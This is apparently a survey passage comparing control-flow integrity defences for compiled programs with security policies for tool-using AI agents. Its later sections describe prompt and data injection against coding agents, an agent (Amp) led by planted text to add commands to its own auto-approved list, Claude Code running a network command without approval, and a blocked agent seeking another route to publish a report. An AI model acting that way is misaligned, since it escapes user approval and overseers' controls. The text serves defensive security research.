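An attacker must still change the return address between the call and the return. Several common library functions write data to an address that they receive as an argument, so an attacker who controls the arguments can make such a function overwrite its own return address. A bug elsewhere in the program can then give the attacker access to every place that calls the function. The attack would be difficult if it required a bug in B itself, because programmers test popular functions thoroughly and bugs tend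 to survive in obscure ones. The attacker can also create a loop that the programmer never wrote. If A calls B twice in a row, the second call can return to the point just after the first, so the program makes the second call again.

### How a shadow stack stops the detour

A shadow stack stops this by keeping a second copy of each return address where the attacker cannot change it. When B finishes, the program compares the two copies. If an attacker has replaced the ordinary copy with an address in C, the copies no longer match and the program stops. If B calls another function before finishing, the program puts that function's return address on top of B's and removes it when the function returns, so the top entry always belongs to the function now finishing.

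*A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (2017) presents the shadow stack as the remedy for the "stateless problem of static CFI" and counts it as an advantage that the method needs no control-flow graph. Its precision for returns therefore doesn't depend on working out in advance where a program might go. Burow, Zhang and Payer (2018), in *Shining Light on Shadow Stacks*, call the mechanism "fully precise" for returns because it matches each return to one call.

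Remembering past calls creates a new weakness, because an attacker might tamper with the record. Burow, Zhang and Payer point out that the tables behind ordinary CFI never change, so a program can keep them in read-only memory. A shadow stack changes with every call, so the program must be able to update it, but an attacker who can write elsewhere in the program's memory must not. *CVA6-CFI* (2026) explains that recent Intel processors have hardware that keeps the shadow stack in a write-protected page of memory and raises an error if a return address doesn't match the stored copy. This protects only return addresses. *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (2024) notes that it doesn't protect the frame pointer, a value stored nearby that a function can use to find its own data.

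Many practical shadow stacks are also slightly looser than the ideal. They let a function return to any caller still waiting on the stack, not only the latest one, because error handling sometimes has to abandon several unfinished functions at once. In the example, this looser rule still stops B from returning to C, because C has made no call and so is not waiting.

A shadow stack protects returns but not looked-up calls. The correct destination of a return is known when the call is made, so the program can record it then. The correct destination of a looked-up call depends on the program's data, and there is no equally simple record of it. Burow and colleagues describe a system called πCFI that tries to use the program's past execution to restrict these calls, enabling permitted destinations only as the program runs. In their tests, it reduced the number of equivalence classes available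 to an attacker by 21.6% compared with the version that lacked this feature. But enabled destinations can accumulate, so the policy may become looser the longer the program runs.

### Six programs under the ideal policy

Carlini and colleagues tested the ideal policy on six programs: the web servers Nginx and Apache, the file-sharing client smbclient, the network analyser Wireshark, the PDF viewer Xpdf and the MySQL database client. Since nobody can build fully precise static CFI, they checked by hand that every looked-up jump and return in their attacks also occurs when the program runs normally.

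They split the evaluation in two. First they took a known bug in each program and asked whether it would still let an attacker write anything to memory. Then they assumed the attacker could do this once and asked what the attacker could achieve with it. The table shows the results for the most ambitious goal, running arbitrary code with all the program's permissions.

| Program | Does the known bug still give control of memory? | Arbitrary code, no shadow stack | Arbitrary code, with a shadow stack |
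|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | Yes | Possible | Not achieved |
| Apache | No | Possible | Possible |
| smbclient | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Wireshark | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| Xpdf | Unknown | Possible | Not achieved |
| MySQL client | Unknown | Possible | Not achieved |

CFI stopped the attack at the first stage only for Apache. Apache's bug wrote a single word too far in memory, and the attacker could not choose that word. On most systems this was harmless, but on some the overwritten word led the program to a record containing function addresses, which an attacker could replace. Under CFI, the attacker could not point those addresses anywhere useful and so never gained a foothold. The last two columns for Apache show what a different, more powerful bug would allow.

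From these results, Carlini and colleagues conclude that powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six programs. The evidence is stronger for Nginx, smbclient and Wireshark, where they showed that the known bug gave an attacker control of memory. For Xpdf and the MySQL client, they could not reproduce the published exploits, so they assumed that an attacker could gain that control.

The shadow stack removed arbitrary code execution in three of the six. In Nginx, for example, a master process starts other programs, while worker processes handle visitors' requests. Without a shadow stack, an attacker in a worker could return into the code that starts programs. The researchers believe the shadow stack makes this impossible, because no legitimate sequence of calls leads from anything a worker does to that code. CFI and the shadow stack in effect separated the privileges of the two processes,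 although nobody had designed them to do so.

This combination achieved almost nothing in smbclient. The program carries out a user's commands on a file server, so an attacker who controls its memory can make it carry out other commands. Wireshark can save files, and an attacker who changes the file name can overwrite any file the user is allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues treat this as equivalent to running arbitrary code. Evans and colleagues, describing the same study, say it achieved remote code execution in only one of the six programs, so the count depends on what qualifies as code execution.

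Less ambitious goals were easier. Even with a shadow stack, an attacker with control of memory could read secrets from all six programs and perform arbitrary computation in all but Nginx. In most cases the researchers needed only C's standard function for formatting text, because a single call to it can carry out any computation on the program's memory. This technique failed on Nginx because its developers had written their own version of the function without the feature that the attack needs.

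Carlini and colleagues conclude that the ideal policy is "neither completely broken" nor "totally secure". They consider CFI without protection for returns insecure, but think CFI with a shadow stack still has value because it forces attackers to tailor each attack to one program and makes some bugs useless to them. Six programs are too few to estimate how often the ideal policy would fail in general, but the successful attacks show that even a perfect map combined with a perfect record of calls does not stop every attack.

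### Attacks that change only the data

Smbclient and Wireshark were easy targets because an attacker could do damage by changing the data they worked on, such as a command or a file name. *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* (Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues, 2019) gives an older example from a remote login server. The server stored the result of its password check in a variable that started at zero, and it opened a session once the variable was nonzero. A bug in the code that handled incoming messages let an attacker change the variable and get a session without a correct password. CFI had nothing to check because the server tested the variable at an ordinary branch, whose two possible destinations are fixed in the code.

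A policy that remembers more might still catch this attack. If the server rejects a password and then opens a session anyway, it has followed a path that no legitimate run follows, and a complete record of its steps would show this. But even a complete record would miss some other attacks. *C-FLAT* (2016) describes an attacker who changes only the address from which a program reads data, so that the program sends out a private key instead of the intended data while executing the same instructions in the same order as in a normal run.

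Carlini and colleagues reserve the term data-only attack for this second kind, in which the whole sequence of instructions matches that of some legitimate run. A control-flow policy cannot stop such an attack, however much execution history it uses. Its decisions depend only on the path the program takes, and the attack takes the same path as the legitimate run, so the policy must allow both or block both.

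CFI therefore has three separate limits, and a remedy for one does not help with the others:

| Limit | An attack that exploits it | Type-based CFI | Fully precise static CFI | Fully precise static CFI with a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecision | A looked-up call reaches a function that has the right type but that no legitimate run calls from there | Allows it | Stops it | Stops it |
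| Lack of memory | A calls B, and B returns to C | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it |
| Blindness to data | The program sends a private key in place of harmless data | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

Attackers can do as much harm by changing a program's data as by hijacking its control flow. Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, traces the research back to 2005, when Chen and colleagues got results similar to control-flow hijacking on several common network servers by changing four kinds of data: configuration settings, user identities, input the program had already checked, and decision results, such as whether a login succeeded. Later researchers showed that an attacker can chain small operations on data into arbitrary computation while the program keeps to permitted paths. Their attacks needed one memory bug and a loop in the program that the attacker could keep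 running.

Long attacks of this kind may still be detectable. Cheng and colleagues reproduced one that steals the private key of a file server called ProFTPD, and it ran the faulty function more than 180 times. They recorded the server's control flow with a tracing feature of Intel processors and found side effects that a detector of unusual behaviour could pick up. But such a detector relies on a statistical judgement about what is normal, and kBouncer had already shown how much normal programs and attacks can overlap. An attack that changes one value once, such as the result of a password check, also gives a detector far less evidence.

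The more direct remedy is to check the data. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining CFI with protection for the data that a program passes to its powerful functions. They think a refined version of data-flow integrity, a defence proposed in 2006 that enforces rules on how data may move through a program, might stop their attacks. The original version derived its rules from an approximate analysis of the code, and they regard it as coarse-grained by later standards, so a policy on data can also be imprecise.

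## The cost and deployment of precise control-flow integrity

The slowdown that had pushed designers towards coarse CFI had mostly gone by 2016, when type-based checks made programs only a few percent slower. But in a 2024 survey of Android and Windows, few programs on most phones had such checks, and only preview builds of Windows had a fine-grained policy. By then, the main obstacles to precise CFI were old code that broke under strict rules and libraries that nobody had protected.

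### What precision costs in speed

An earlier survey that Burow and colleagues cite found that defences that slow programs by more than 10% rarely come into wide use, and that industry wants slowdowns under 5%. Burow and colleagues measured several CFI systems against these thresholds on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of test programs. The table gives their averages, along with figures for bin-CFI and Lockdown from those systems' designers. Control Flow Guard is Microsoft's CFI system for Windows.

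| System | Where a looked-up call may go | Protection for returns | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Flow Guard | Any function marked as a possible destination | None | 2.3% |
| πCFI | Functions of a matching type, enabled as the program runs | Equivalence classes | 4.0% |
| LLVM's CFI, version 3.9 | Functions of the expected type | None | 4.4% |
| πCFI, stricter setting | Same as πCFI | More equivalence classes | 5.8% |
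| Bin-CFI | Any function the analysis finds | Return to just after any call | 8.5% |
| Lockdown | Functions that the calling library defines or imports | Shadow stack | 19% |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the systems used different compilers and some could not run every test program. The two πCFI rows, with and without one compiler shortcut, are the cleanest comparison. When a function ends by calling another, compilers often replace that call with a jump, so the second function returns directly to the first one's caller. This saves time but makes it harder to tell where each function may return. Turning the shortcut off lets πCFI sort returns into more classes, and that alone raises the average slowdown above 5%.

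Precision explains less of the difference in overhead across the rest of the table. Burow and colleagues consider bin-CFI and Control Flow Guard about equally precise, yet bin-CFI adds nearly four times as much overhead. Bin-CFI inserts its checks into compiled code, while Microsoft's compiler inserts Control Flow Guard's checks as it compiles the source code and can make them more efficient.

Lockdown also works without source code. It translates a program's machine code piece by piece as the program runs, and adds a check wherever the program looks up a destination. *Fine-Grained Control-Flow Integrity through Binary Hardening*, by Payer, Barresi and Gross, reports a slowdown of 19% on average for SPEC CPU2006 and 150% for the Perl benchmark, which looks up destinations constantly. The Apache web server slowed by only 1.83% to 7.87%, depending on the configuration, probably because a web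 server spends much of its time waiting for the network and the operating system.

Lockdown's precision depends on how programmers divided the code into libraries. A library may call only functions that it defines or imports, so splitting the same code into more libraries gives a finer policy. Payer and colleagues counted 297 libraries in LibreOffice and 29 in Firefox.

Precision is harder to measure than slowdown. Burow and colleagues propose a score that divides the number of equivalence classes by the size of the largest one, so a policy scores higher if it has many classes and none is very large. Like AIR, the score doesn't account for how useful the destinations are to an attacker. Their detailed results do not give a clear ranking. LLVM's CFI had larger classes on average than some rivals but fewer extremely large ones, and Burow and colleagues think it could therefore be more secure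 in practice.

### The conjecture that something has to give

Wang and Liu (2019), in *GPT Conjecture*, proposed that a CFI system can have at most two of three properties: granularity, performance and timeliness, which give the conjecture its name. They define them as follows:

- Fine granularity means that the policy never merges the sets of destinations that an ordinary analysis finds for two different jumps.
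- Acceptable performance means less than 10% extra running time, and less than double the memory for code, global data, heap or stack.
- Preventive protection means that the system checks each jump before the program makes it, not afterwards from a log.

None of the 32 systems surveyed had all three properties. PathArmor, for example, is fine-grained and adds only 3% to the running time, but it checks jumps after they happen, which gives an attacker time to do damage.

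Two of the 32, MCFI and its successor πCFI, come close to being counterexamples. Both are fine-grained and preventive, and they add 5% or less to the running time. Wang and Liu rule them out because of memory overhead, since each reserves 4 GB of address space for its tables. But reserving address space does not by itself use physical memory, and Wang and Liu inferred the overhead without measuring it.

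Wang and Liu also argue that hardware does not remove the trade-off. They cite GRIFFIN, which records jumps with a tracing feature of Intel processors and checks them on spare processor cores. Its fine-grained policy slowed programs by 11.9%, and most of its checks came late.

FineIBT, which followed in 2023, is a harder case for the conjecture. It builds on the marker instructions in Intel's Indirect Branch Tracking. Before the call, the program loads a number identifying the expected equivalence class. Just after the marker, the function compares that number with its own, and the program halts if they differ. This check happens after the jump but before the function's body runs, so the protection is still preventive.

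*FineIBT* reports slowdowns of at most 1.94% on a newer version of the SPEC benchmarks and at most 1.92% on applications such as Nginx and Redis. LLVM's CFI slowed the same benchmarks by up to 7.89%. FineIBT runs the same comparison however strict the policy is, so a finer policy adds no running time once someone has worked out the classes. It does make programs 2% to 19% larger.

Whether FineIBT refutes the conjecture depends on the definition of fine. FineIBT gives each function a single number. Suppose one jump may go to *f* or *g*, and another may go to *g* or *h*. Both jumps must use *g*'s number, so *f* and *h* need that number too, and each jump can now reach all three functions. This merging makes FineIBT coarse by Wang and Liu's definition, but it can still enforce a policy that is fine-grained in the usual sense, where the number of classes depends on the program, with little overhead.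 Wang and Liu acknowledge they cannot prove the conjecture. It may still hold for policies too precise to express with one number per function, but it gives little reason to think that type-based CFI must be slow.

### Strict rules and working programs

Even a fast check is of little use if it stops programs from working. Much C code calls functions through pointers whose types do not exactly match, or passes functions between separately built libraries, and a type-based policy treats these calls as attacks. Burow and colleagues had to patch three of the SPEC programs before they would run with LLVM's CFI, and two more did not run at all.

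*CFIghter* (Houy, Kreyssig and Bartel, 2025) tries to automate the repairs. It builds a program with LLVM's strict checks, runs its test suite and looks for tests that fail only because of CFI. It then relaxes the checks at the points responsible and repeats the process until the tests pass or it can make no more repairs. On util-linux, a large collection of basic Linux tools, it fixed 95.8% of the false alarms and kept the strict check at more than 89% of indirect calls, whose targets are looked up at run time.

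The repairs cover only the false alarms that the tests trigger. If the tests miss one, the program will crash for the first person who uses the feature that causes it. Each exception also removes some protection, and the calls with relaxed checks may be the ones useful to an attacker.

### What Android phones ran

Becker and colleagues examined 33 Android system images from seven vendors, containing more than 77,000 files, and two preview builds of Windows. Android has used LLVM's type-based CFI for some components since version 8.1. The table shows how widely five recent phones used it. For programs that had CFI, the last column gives the average share of their library dependencies that lacked it.

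| Phone | Programs with CFI | Libraries with CFI | Unprotected share of a protected program's libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi 13 | 48% | 65% | 76% |
| Google Pixel 7 | 7% | 17% | 85% |
| Samsung Galaxy S22 | 7% | 12% | 87% |
| Oppo Reno 8 5G | 6% | 8% | 87% |
| Vivo V25 | 6% | 7% | 88% |

On the Vivo phone, 94% of programs and 93% of libraries had no CFI. The Xiaomi phone shows that much wider coverage was possible. Between Android 10 and Android 14, the share of programs with CFI in Google's generic images rose from 5% to 9%, while the share of libraries fell from 9% to 8%. Protection for returns spread faster. By Android 14, 39% of programs in those images used pointer authentication, in which the processor attaches a cryptographic code to a return address and checks it before the function returns. Pointer authentication is somewhat weaker than a hardware shadow stack, because an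 attacker can sometimes substitute another validly signed address.

Android's CFI was often precise where it was used. Most equivalence classes had a single member, which leaves an attacker no choice of destination. But every program that Becker and colleagues analysed depended on at least one library without CFI, and they concluded that this made the enforcement ineffective.

### How one library undoes the precision elsewhere

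A program and its libraries share the same memory, so a looked-up call in one can reach code in another. LLVM's CFI checks such a call against a list of valid destinations in the library being called. A library built without CFI has no such list, and LLVM allows calls into it because blocking them would break every program that uses an older library.

It allows the call even if the programmer never meant it to go to that library. Let *T*ⱼ be the set of destinations that the policy permits for jump *j* in protected code, and let *U* be all the code in unprotected libraries. An attacker who controls the jump can then reach

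|*T*ⱼ| + |*U*|

destinations. A better policy makes *T*ⱼ smaller but has no effect on *U*. The C library on Ubuntu 14.04 has about 1.8 MB of code, according to Burow and colleagues. If such a library has no CFI, a jump with one permitted destination really has about 1.8 million, and reducing a class from fifty functions to one makes almost no difference.

Unprotected libraries also contain calls whose targets are looked up at run time, and nothing checks those targets. An attacker who redirects one of these calls can send execution anywhere, including into the middle of protected code. On the Android phones, the C library never had CFI, although attackers had been taking gadgets from C libraries for more than a decade.

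Becker and colleagues therefore describe CFI as all-or-nothing. That is fair if the attacker knows which libraries lack protection, though an attack not adapted to CFI may still fail. Lockdown avoids leaving libraries unprotected by translating each one as it loads, but few vendors would accept its 19% slowdown.

### Control Flow Guard and its successor

In November 2014, Microsoft released Control Flow Guard, a coarse form of control-flow integrity built into Windows. Windows keeps a map of memory that marks where valid functions start. An indirect call, whose target is looked up while the program runs, may go to any of those functions, so they all form one equivalence class. *Extreme Flow Guard (xFG) and Kernel Data Protection (KDP) Coming to Windows*, an article in the trade publication Petri, attributes this looseness to concessions for speed and older applications, but adds that Control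 Flow Guard had stopped some attacks on previously unknown flaws.

Microsoft then developed eXtended Flow Guard (XFG), which stores a number derived largely from the function's type just before each function and checks it before a call. In the Windows 11 preview that Becker and colleagues examined for Intel-type processors, 86% of program and library files used XFG, another 12% had only Control Flow Guard, and fewer than 3% had neither. Within the XFG files, an average of about 4% of the listed functions lacked the new check, and any call in the same file could reach them. Released versions of Windows still had only the coarse policy.

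Connor McGarr, a software engineer at Prelude Security, said at the 2025 Black Hat conference that Microsoft had never fully deployed XFG and had deprecated it. McGarr describes Control Flow Guard, which remains, as coarse and notes that Windows does not use Intel's Indirect Branch Tracking, the feature FineIBT builds on.

Microsoft has made more progress with returns. Windows has offered hardware shadow stacks for ordinary programs since 2019, and McGarr dates support in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to Windows 11 version 22H2. Microsoft's *Kernel Mode Hardware-enforced Stack Protection* describes the same protection for Windows Server 2025. Windows can therefore check returns precisely while checking looked-up calls coarsely. According to McGarr, most public research on bypassing these defences still uses known weaknesses in the coarse call checks, such as calling a valid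 function that the programmer did not intend.

Linux was further behind when Becker and colleagues checked four major distributions in September 2023. None enabled LLVM's CFI for the kernel by default or shipped a kernel new enough to support shadow stacks for applications. Two years later, Houy and colleagues still described adoption on Linux as a struggle and support in the Chromium and Firefox browsers as limited.

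### Precision and coverage

These systems differ in precision, which is how closely a policy limits the jumps it checks, and in coverage, which is how much of the running code it checks. A single label such as "fine-grained" does not separate the two.

| System | Precision where it applies | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM's CFI on Android | High: most classes have one member | Low: under a fifth of programs and libraries on four of the five phones |
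| Control Flow Guard on Windows | Low: one class for all valid functions | High: about 97% of files in the preview build, counting those with XFG |
| Lockdown | Medium: depends on how the code is split into libraries | High: every library the program loads |

Improving coverage does not make up for a lack of precision, or the reverse. Adding Control Flow Guard to the last 3% of Windows files would still let each call go to any valid function, and splitting Android's classes of allowed targets further would still leave its C library unprotected. Coverage and precision also need different measurements, because class sizes describe only the code that has a policy. Judged by class size alone, the Android phones would have looked well protected.

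## Where tool-using agents resemble attacked programs and where they differ

Researchers who study agents have borrowed much of their vocabulary from attacks on compiled programs. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a survey of publicly available MCP tools, calls a tool a "gadget" if an attacker could use it to bring in outside content, collect private data or send that data out. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) compares chains of ordinary developer tools with return-oriented programming, which chains snippets of existing code. *AgentArmor* (2025) treats a tool call as a function call, the tool's output as the function's return value, and the model's written reasoning as the code inside the function.

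If agents are like programs in this way, the history of CFI should predict which agent policies will fail. The table pairs the main ideas in CFI with their counterparts for agents.

| Attacked program | Agent | What a matching policy can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A looked-up jump takes its destination from a permitted set | The model takes its next tool from an approved list | A harmful order of permitted steps |
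| A type check requires a function of the expected type | An argument rule requires values of an expected form or range | A value that fits the rule but is wrong for the task |
| A shadow stack records where each call came from | A stateful policy records earlier calls | Anything the record leaves out |
| A data-only attack changes a value while the path stays legitimate | An attacker corrupts an argument while the tools and their order stay legitimate | The whole attack, if the policy checks only the path |

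### How closely the pairs match

Tool-using agents most closely resemble attacked programs in their list of approved tools. Any tool on the list may follow any other, so the whole list forms one equivalence class, as in the coarsest control-flow integrity (CFI) policies.

Type checks also have a counterpart in agent systems, many of which compare each call with a schema that lists the fields a tool accepts and the type of each. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, points out that a call can pass this check even when an attacker could have written the text its values came from. Suppose an agent reads the log of a failed software build. The log is a reasonable source for the name of the file that failed, but not for the field that records whether someone has approved the fix. The schema accepts values from the log in both fields. An argument rule can be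 stricter than a type check because it can list particular values, such as the addresses an agent may write to.

The shadow stack, the most precise part of CFI, has no direct equivalent for agents. A function has one correct place to return to, but an agent that has just read a salary file might reasonably summarise it, draw a chart or open another file. A record of earlier calls can rule out some next steps, such as an outbound email, but it cannot identify the right one. Someone also has to decide which earlier calls matter and what they rule out, while a shadow stack requires no such decisions.

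Tool-using agents face a close counterpart to data-only attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the attacker cannot change which tools an agent calls but influences the data passed to them, so that private information reaches the wrong person. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could mistake planted data for data from a trusted source.

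These attacks are also easier to start on an agent. An attacker usually needs a memory bug to change a value inside a compiled program, whereas an agent reads outside text in normal operation. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that a model's output must reflect any data it acts on. They conclude that outside text can corrupt the arguments an agent passes to its tools even if the agent never obeys a planted instruction.

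An attacker may also be able to tamper with the policy itself, a risk that agents share with shadow stacks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this weakness in Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file. Planted text could make Amp add commands to the list of those it ran without approval.

### An agent has no fixed graph

A compiler fixes a program's instructions before the program runs, so the program has a control-flow graph even if nobody can compute it exactly. In an agent, by contrast, the model chooses the sequence of calls during the run. Jiang and colleagues note that the sequence depends on the wording of the request, the text the agent retrieves and what each tool returns, so an unsafe sequence may be discovered only when the agent carries it out.

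Christodorescu and colleagues go further and argue that an agent has no program to analyse, because the model "represents all possible programs at once". A phone app's developer can declare what the app needs, and a reviewer can check that declaration against the code. An agent has only a user's request, and the next request may be quite different. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in a project tracker, which requires permission to write in the comment box, and then to summarise the same issue, which requires only permission to read.

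For a program, fully precise static CFI permits a single set *E* of legitimate jumps. For an agent, each task *t* has its own set *E*ₜ, which contains the tool calls that some legitimate way of doing the task would make. A stateless policy that must serve every task without breaking any of them has to permit

⋃ₜ *E*ₜ

which is every call that belongs to at least one of those sets. For a general office assistant, that is nearly everything its tools can do, because some user will have a good reason for almost any call. A policy written for one task needs to permit only that task's *E*ₜ, which may be very small. Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity for agents along these lines, as keeping to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

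Web browsers are compiled programs that partly resemble agents. A browser has a fixed graph, but it runs scripts from sites its makers have never seen, and the graph reveals little about what those scripts do. Christodorescu and colleagues compare these scripts to the instructions an agent picks up while it works. But a browser knows which address a script came from and can confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access. Agents have no reliable way to do either with the instructions they pick up.

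Tool-using agents and attacked programs also share mathematical limits. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program that behaves like some known dangerous one. Their proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs the dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will run the dangerous program requires predicting whether the harmless one will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program.

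The same limit applies to compiled programs, and CFI's designers responded by approximating, which agent policies can also do. Franco and Gershenson show that no check can block every dangerous program and nothing else, but a check can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones. They also show that the question becomes decidable when the agent's running time, stored values and context are all limited and an algorithm can recognise the dangerous programs, though the answer may still take far too long to compute.

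### Fewer tools than gadgets, but more powerful ones

The minimal program that Carlini and colleagues used against coarse CFI contained 128,929 gadgets before they applied any policy. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 agent applications with an average of about 50 tools each. That is few enough for a defender to write down by hand what each tool reads, changes and sends, which would be impossible for 128,929 gadgets.

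Each tool also does far more than a gadget. A gadget might load one value into the processor, while a tool can read a whole document or send a message. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a leak that needs only two permitted tools, one that reads files and one that sends web requests. If an agent had 50 tools and nine tenths were removed, the remaining five could easily include both.

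A tool may also do more than its name suggests. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Claude Code once ran a common network diagnostic command without asking for approval, even though planted text could make the agent leak secrets through it. An interpreter is the extreme case because it runs whatever code the agent gives it. According to Franco and Gershenson, putting an interpreter on an approved list moves the danger from the choice of program to the data the program receives. A single approved interpreter can then do what an attacker would need many gadgets to do in a compiled program.

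Tools in a harmful chain can also be hard to connect. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* notes that the tools never call each other in code. The agent uses one tool, perhaps edits some files, and uses another several turns later. The tools are linked only by what they leave in the shared workspace. A scanner that examines each tool's code before release will not detect that link.

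### Attacks made of text, and harm without an attacker

Attacking an agent requires no memory bug or gadgets, and the attacker may only have to write something the agent will read. Christodorescu and colleagues collected 11 real attacks on agents partly to show that the attackers did not need sophisticated technical tools.

Text is a less dependable weapon than a memory bug, though. A working exploit usually succeeds again on an identical copy of the program, whereas a model may ignore a planted instruction. But an attacker can often try again. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

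1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker who adapts the text after each failure could do better. This is why Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a component that only probably follows its rules.

An agent can cause harm even when no one attacks it. CFI assumes that a program follows its control-flow graph unless it is attacked, so a forbidden jump is evidence of an attack. Schneider and colleagues instead treat the agent as unpredictable and define the threat as violations that emerge when permitted calls combine. In one of their examples, an agent passes confidential records from a database to a planning tool that lacks the access controls those records require. This breaks the policy even though no data leaves the organisation.

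Faults between the model and the tool can also cause wrong actions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell calls (commands to the operating system) from real sessions. Claude Code's shell tool altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Among the calls whose backslashes changed, 80.7% ran the wrong action without reporting an error. A policy that checks the call as the model wrote it could therefore approve one command while the computer runs another. Judging failures from the agents' transcripts alone attributed 95.1% of them to the model, although the path between model and program had caused more than half.

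### What happens after a block

A false alarm from CFI crashes the program, but a blocked agent receives a refusal and can ask the user or look for another way to do the job. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tested agents with unreliable tools, found that effective agents recovered by using further observations to revise their reasoning, rather than only by making more calls. Agents also stop to ask questions when nothing has blocked them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's research, reports that on complex tasks Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

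Agent policies can tolerate more false alarms than control-flow integrity (CFI) could. Schneider and colleagues argue that an organisation can recover from a policy that is too strict but not from one that is too loose. This is broadly right for actions with outside effects, such as sending an email, which nobody can reliably take back. But a blocked agent may look for another route and find a worse one, as Claude did when it tried to publish a report on a public site. A late block also doesn't undo earlier steps, so an agent stopped at its fourth call may already have changed files in its second.

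Digital Watch also reports that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, and that a tiny fraction, such as messages to outsiders, are irreversible. Because a long session contains many actions, the share of sessions with an irreversible action can be much higher. If one action in 1,000 were irreversible and a session had 200 actions, about 18% of sessions would include at least one, assuming these actions occur independently.

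### Why nobody can approve every sequence

An organisation might try to avoid these problems by reviewing the possible sequences of tools in advance and approving the safe ones. With *n* tools, there are *n*ᵏ sequences of *k* calls if the agent may use a tool more than once. For 20 tools and chains of four calls, that gives

20⁴ = 160,000

At one minute per sequence, the review would take about 2,667 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. One more tool would add 34,481 sequences. With 50 tools, there would be 6.25 million sequences of four.

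These figures count only tool names. If each of the 20 tools had just ten meaningfully different settings, such as ten folders to read from or ten groups to write to, there would be 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, chains of four calls.

Many of those sequences would be useless, and a computer could test the rest quickly if someone had described each tool in machine-readable form. Schneider and colleagues did this for a catalogue of 32 tools, which has 992 ordered pairs and 4,960 possible sets of three. But the names of the tools may not determine whether a sequence is harmful, and a faster review would not fix that. The sequence that leaks the salary figures is routine work if the file contains a press release instead, and a list of approved sequences has to allow both or block both.

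Approving pairs of tools instead would cut the work to 400 decisions. But in the salary example, every neighbouring pair would pass, because the file reader may reasonably come before the web tool, the web tool before the summariser, and the summariser before email. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* describes the same problem in chains of three or four steps, where the middle tools reformat or pass on the data.

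Checking every pair of tools in a session, adjacent or not, would catch the combination of the file reader and email, but it can still miss conflicts that involve three tools. Schneider and colleagues give an example with three network zones, A, B and C. One tool may run in A or B, another in B or C, and the last in A or C. Any two of them share a zone, but no zone allows all three. They say the zone rule is the only one of their rules for combining tool policies where checking pairs can give a different answer from checking the full set.

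### What ChainFuzzer found

Wu and colleagues' program, ChainFuzzer, looks for dangerous chains of tools without listing every possible sequence. It reads the source code of an agent's tools to find those whose input can influence a dangerous operation, such as running a command. It then traces back to other tools that could supply that input, and a language model discards chains that no realistic task would use. This left 2,388 candidate chains across 20 applications with 998 tools, an average of about 119 chains per application.

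The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and selected applications from the most popular results. Each application needed at least 2,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and had to support tasks with several tools. The selection ranged from OpenClaw, with 198,000 stars, to Lagent, with 2,200. It covers well-known open-source projects, including agent-building toolkits such as LangChain, but not commercial agents whose code is private.

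To confirm a flaw, Wu and colleagues first needed a request that made the agent follow the chosen chain five times in a row. They found one for 2,213 of the chains, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. They then supplied test input and checked what happened at the dangerous operation. They counted a flaw that involved running commands as confirmed if the operation received text the test input had influenced. For other flaws, they also looked for a sign of the effect, such as a request that reached an internal address.

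They confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 applications. Jiang and colleagues describe all 365 as multi-tool vulnerabilities, but in the original breakdown, 302 need several tools and 63 need only one. The table shows what the flaws would let an attacker do and who would supply the harmful input.

| What the attacker could do | Input from a malicious user | Input from outside content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
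| Run operating system commands | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Make the server send requests to internal addresses | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Run program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Alter database queries | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Have a page template carry out inserted text | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| **All kinds** | **225** | **140** | **365** |

About 62% of the flaws assume a malicious user. That threat makes sense for an agent that a company hosts for strangers, who should not be able to run commands on its server. It matters much less for an agent on someone's own computer, where the user can run commands anyway. The other 140 flaws are closer to prompt injection, because the harmful input arrives in web pages, files or database records. Only 63 of all the flaws need just one tool, so at least 77 of these 140 need more than one.

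None of the five kinds covers the salary email, because ChainFuzzer looks for untrusted input that reaches a dangerous operation, not confidential data that reaches an outsider. A search for such leaks could find many more chains, or different ones.

The results are good evidence that testing tools one at a time misses many flaws. When Wu and colleagues switched off the search for chains, ChainFuzzer found only the 63 single-tool flaws and missed the 302 that involve several tools. The ratio of 302 to 63 is harder to interpret, because many chains can end in the same dangerous tool. The 365 flaws end in at most 199 dangerous tools, so some of them share a tool and perhaps a fix.

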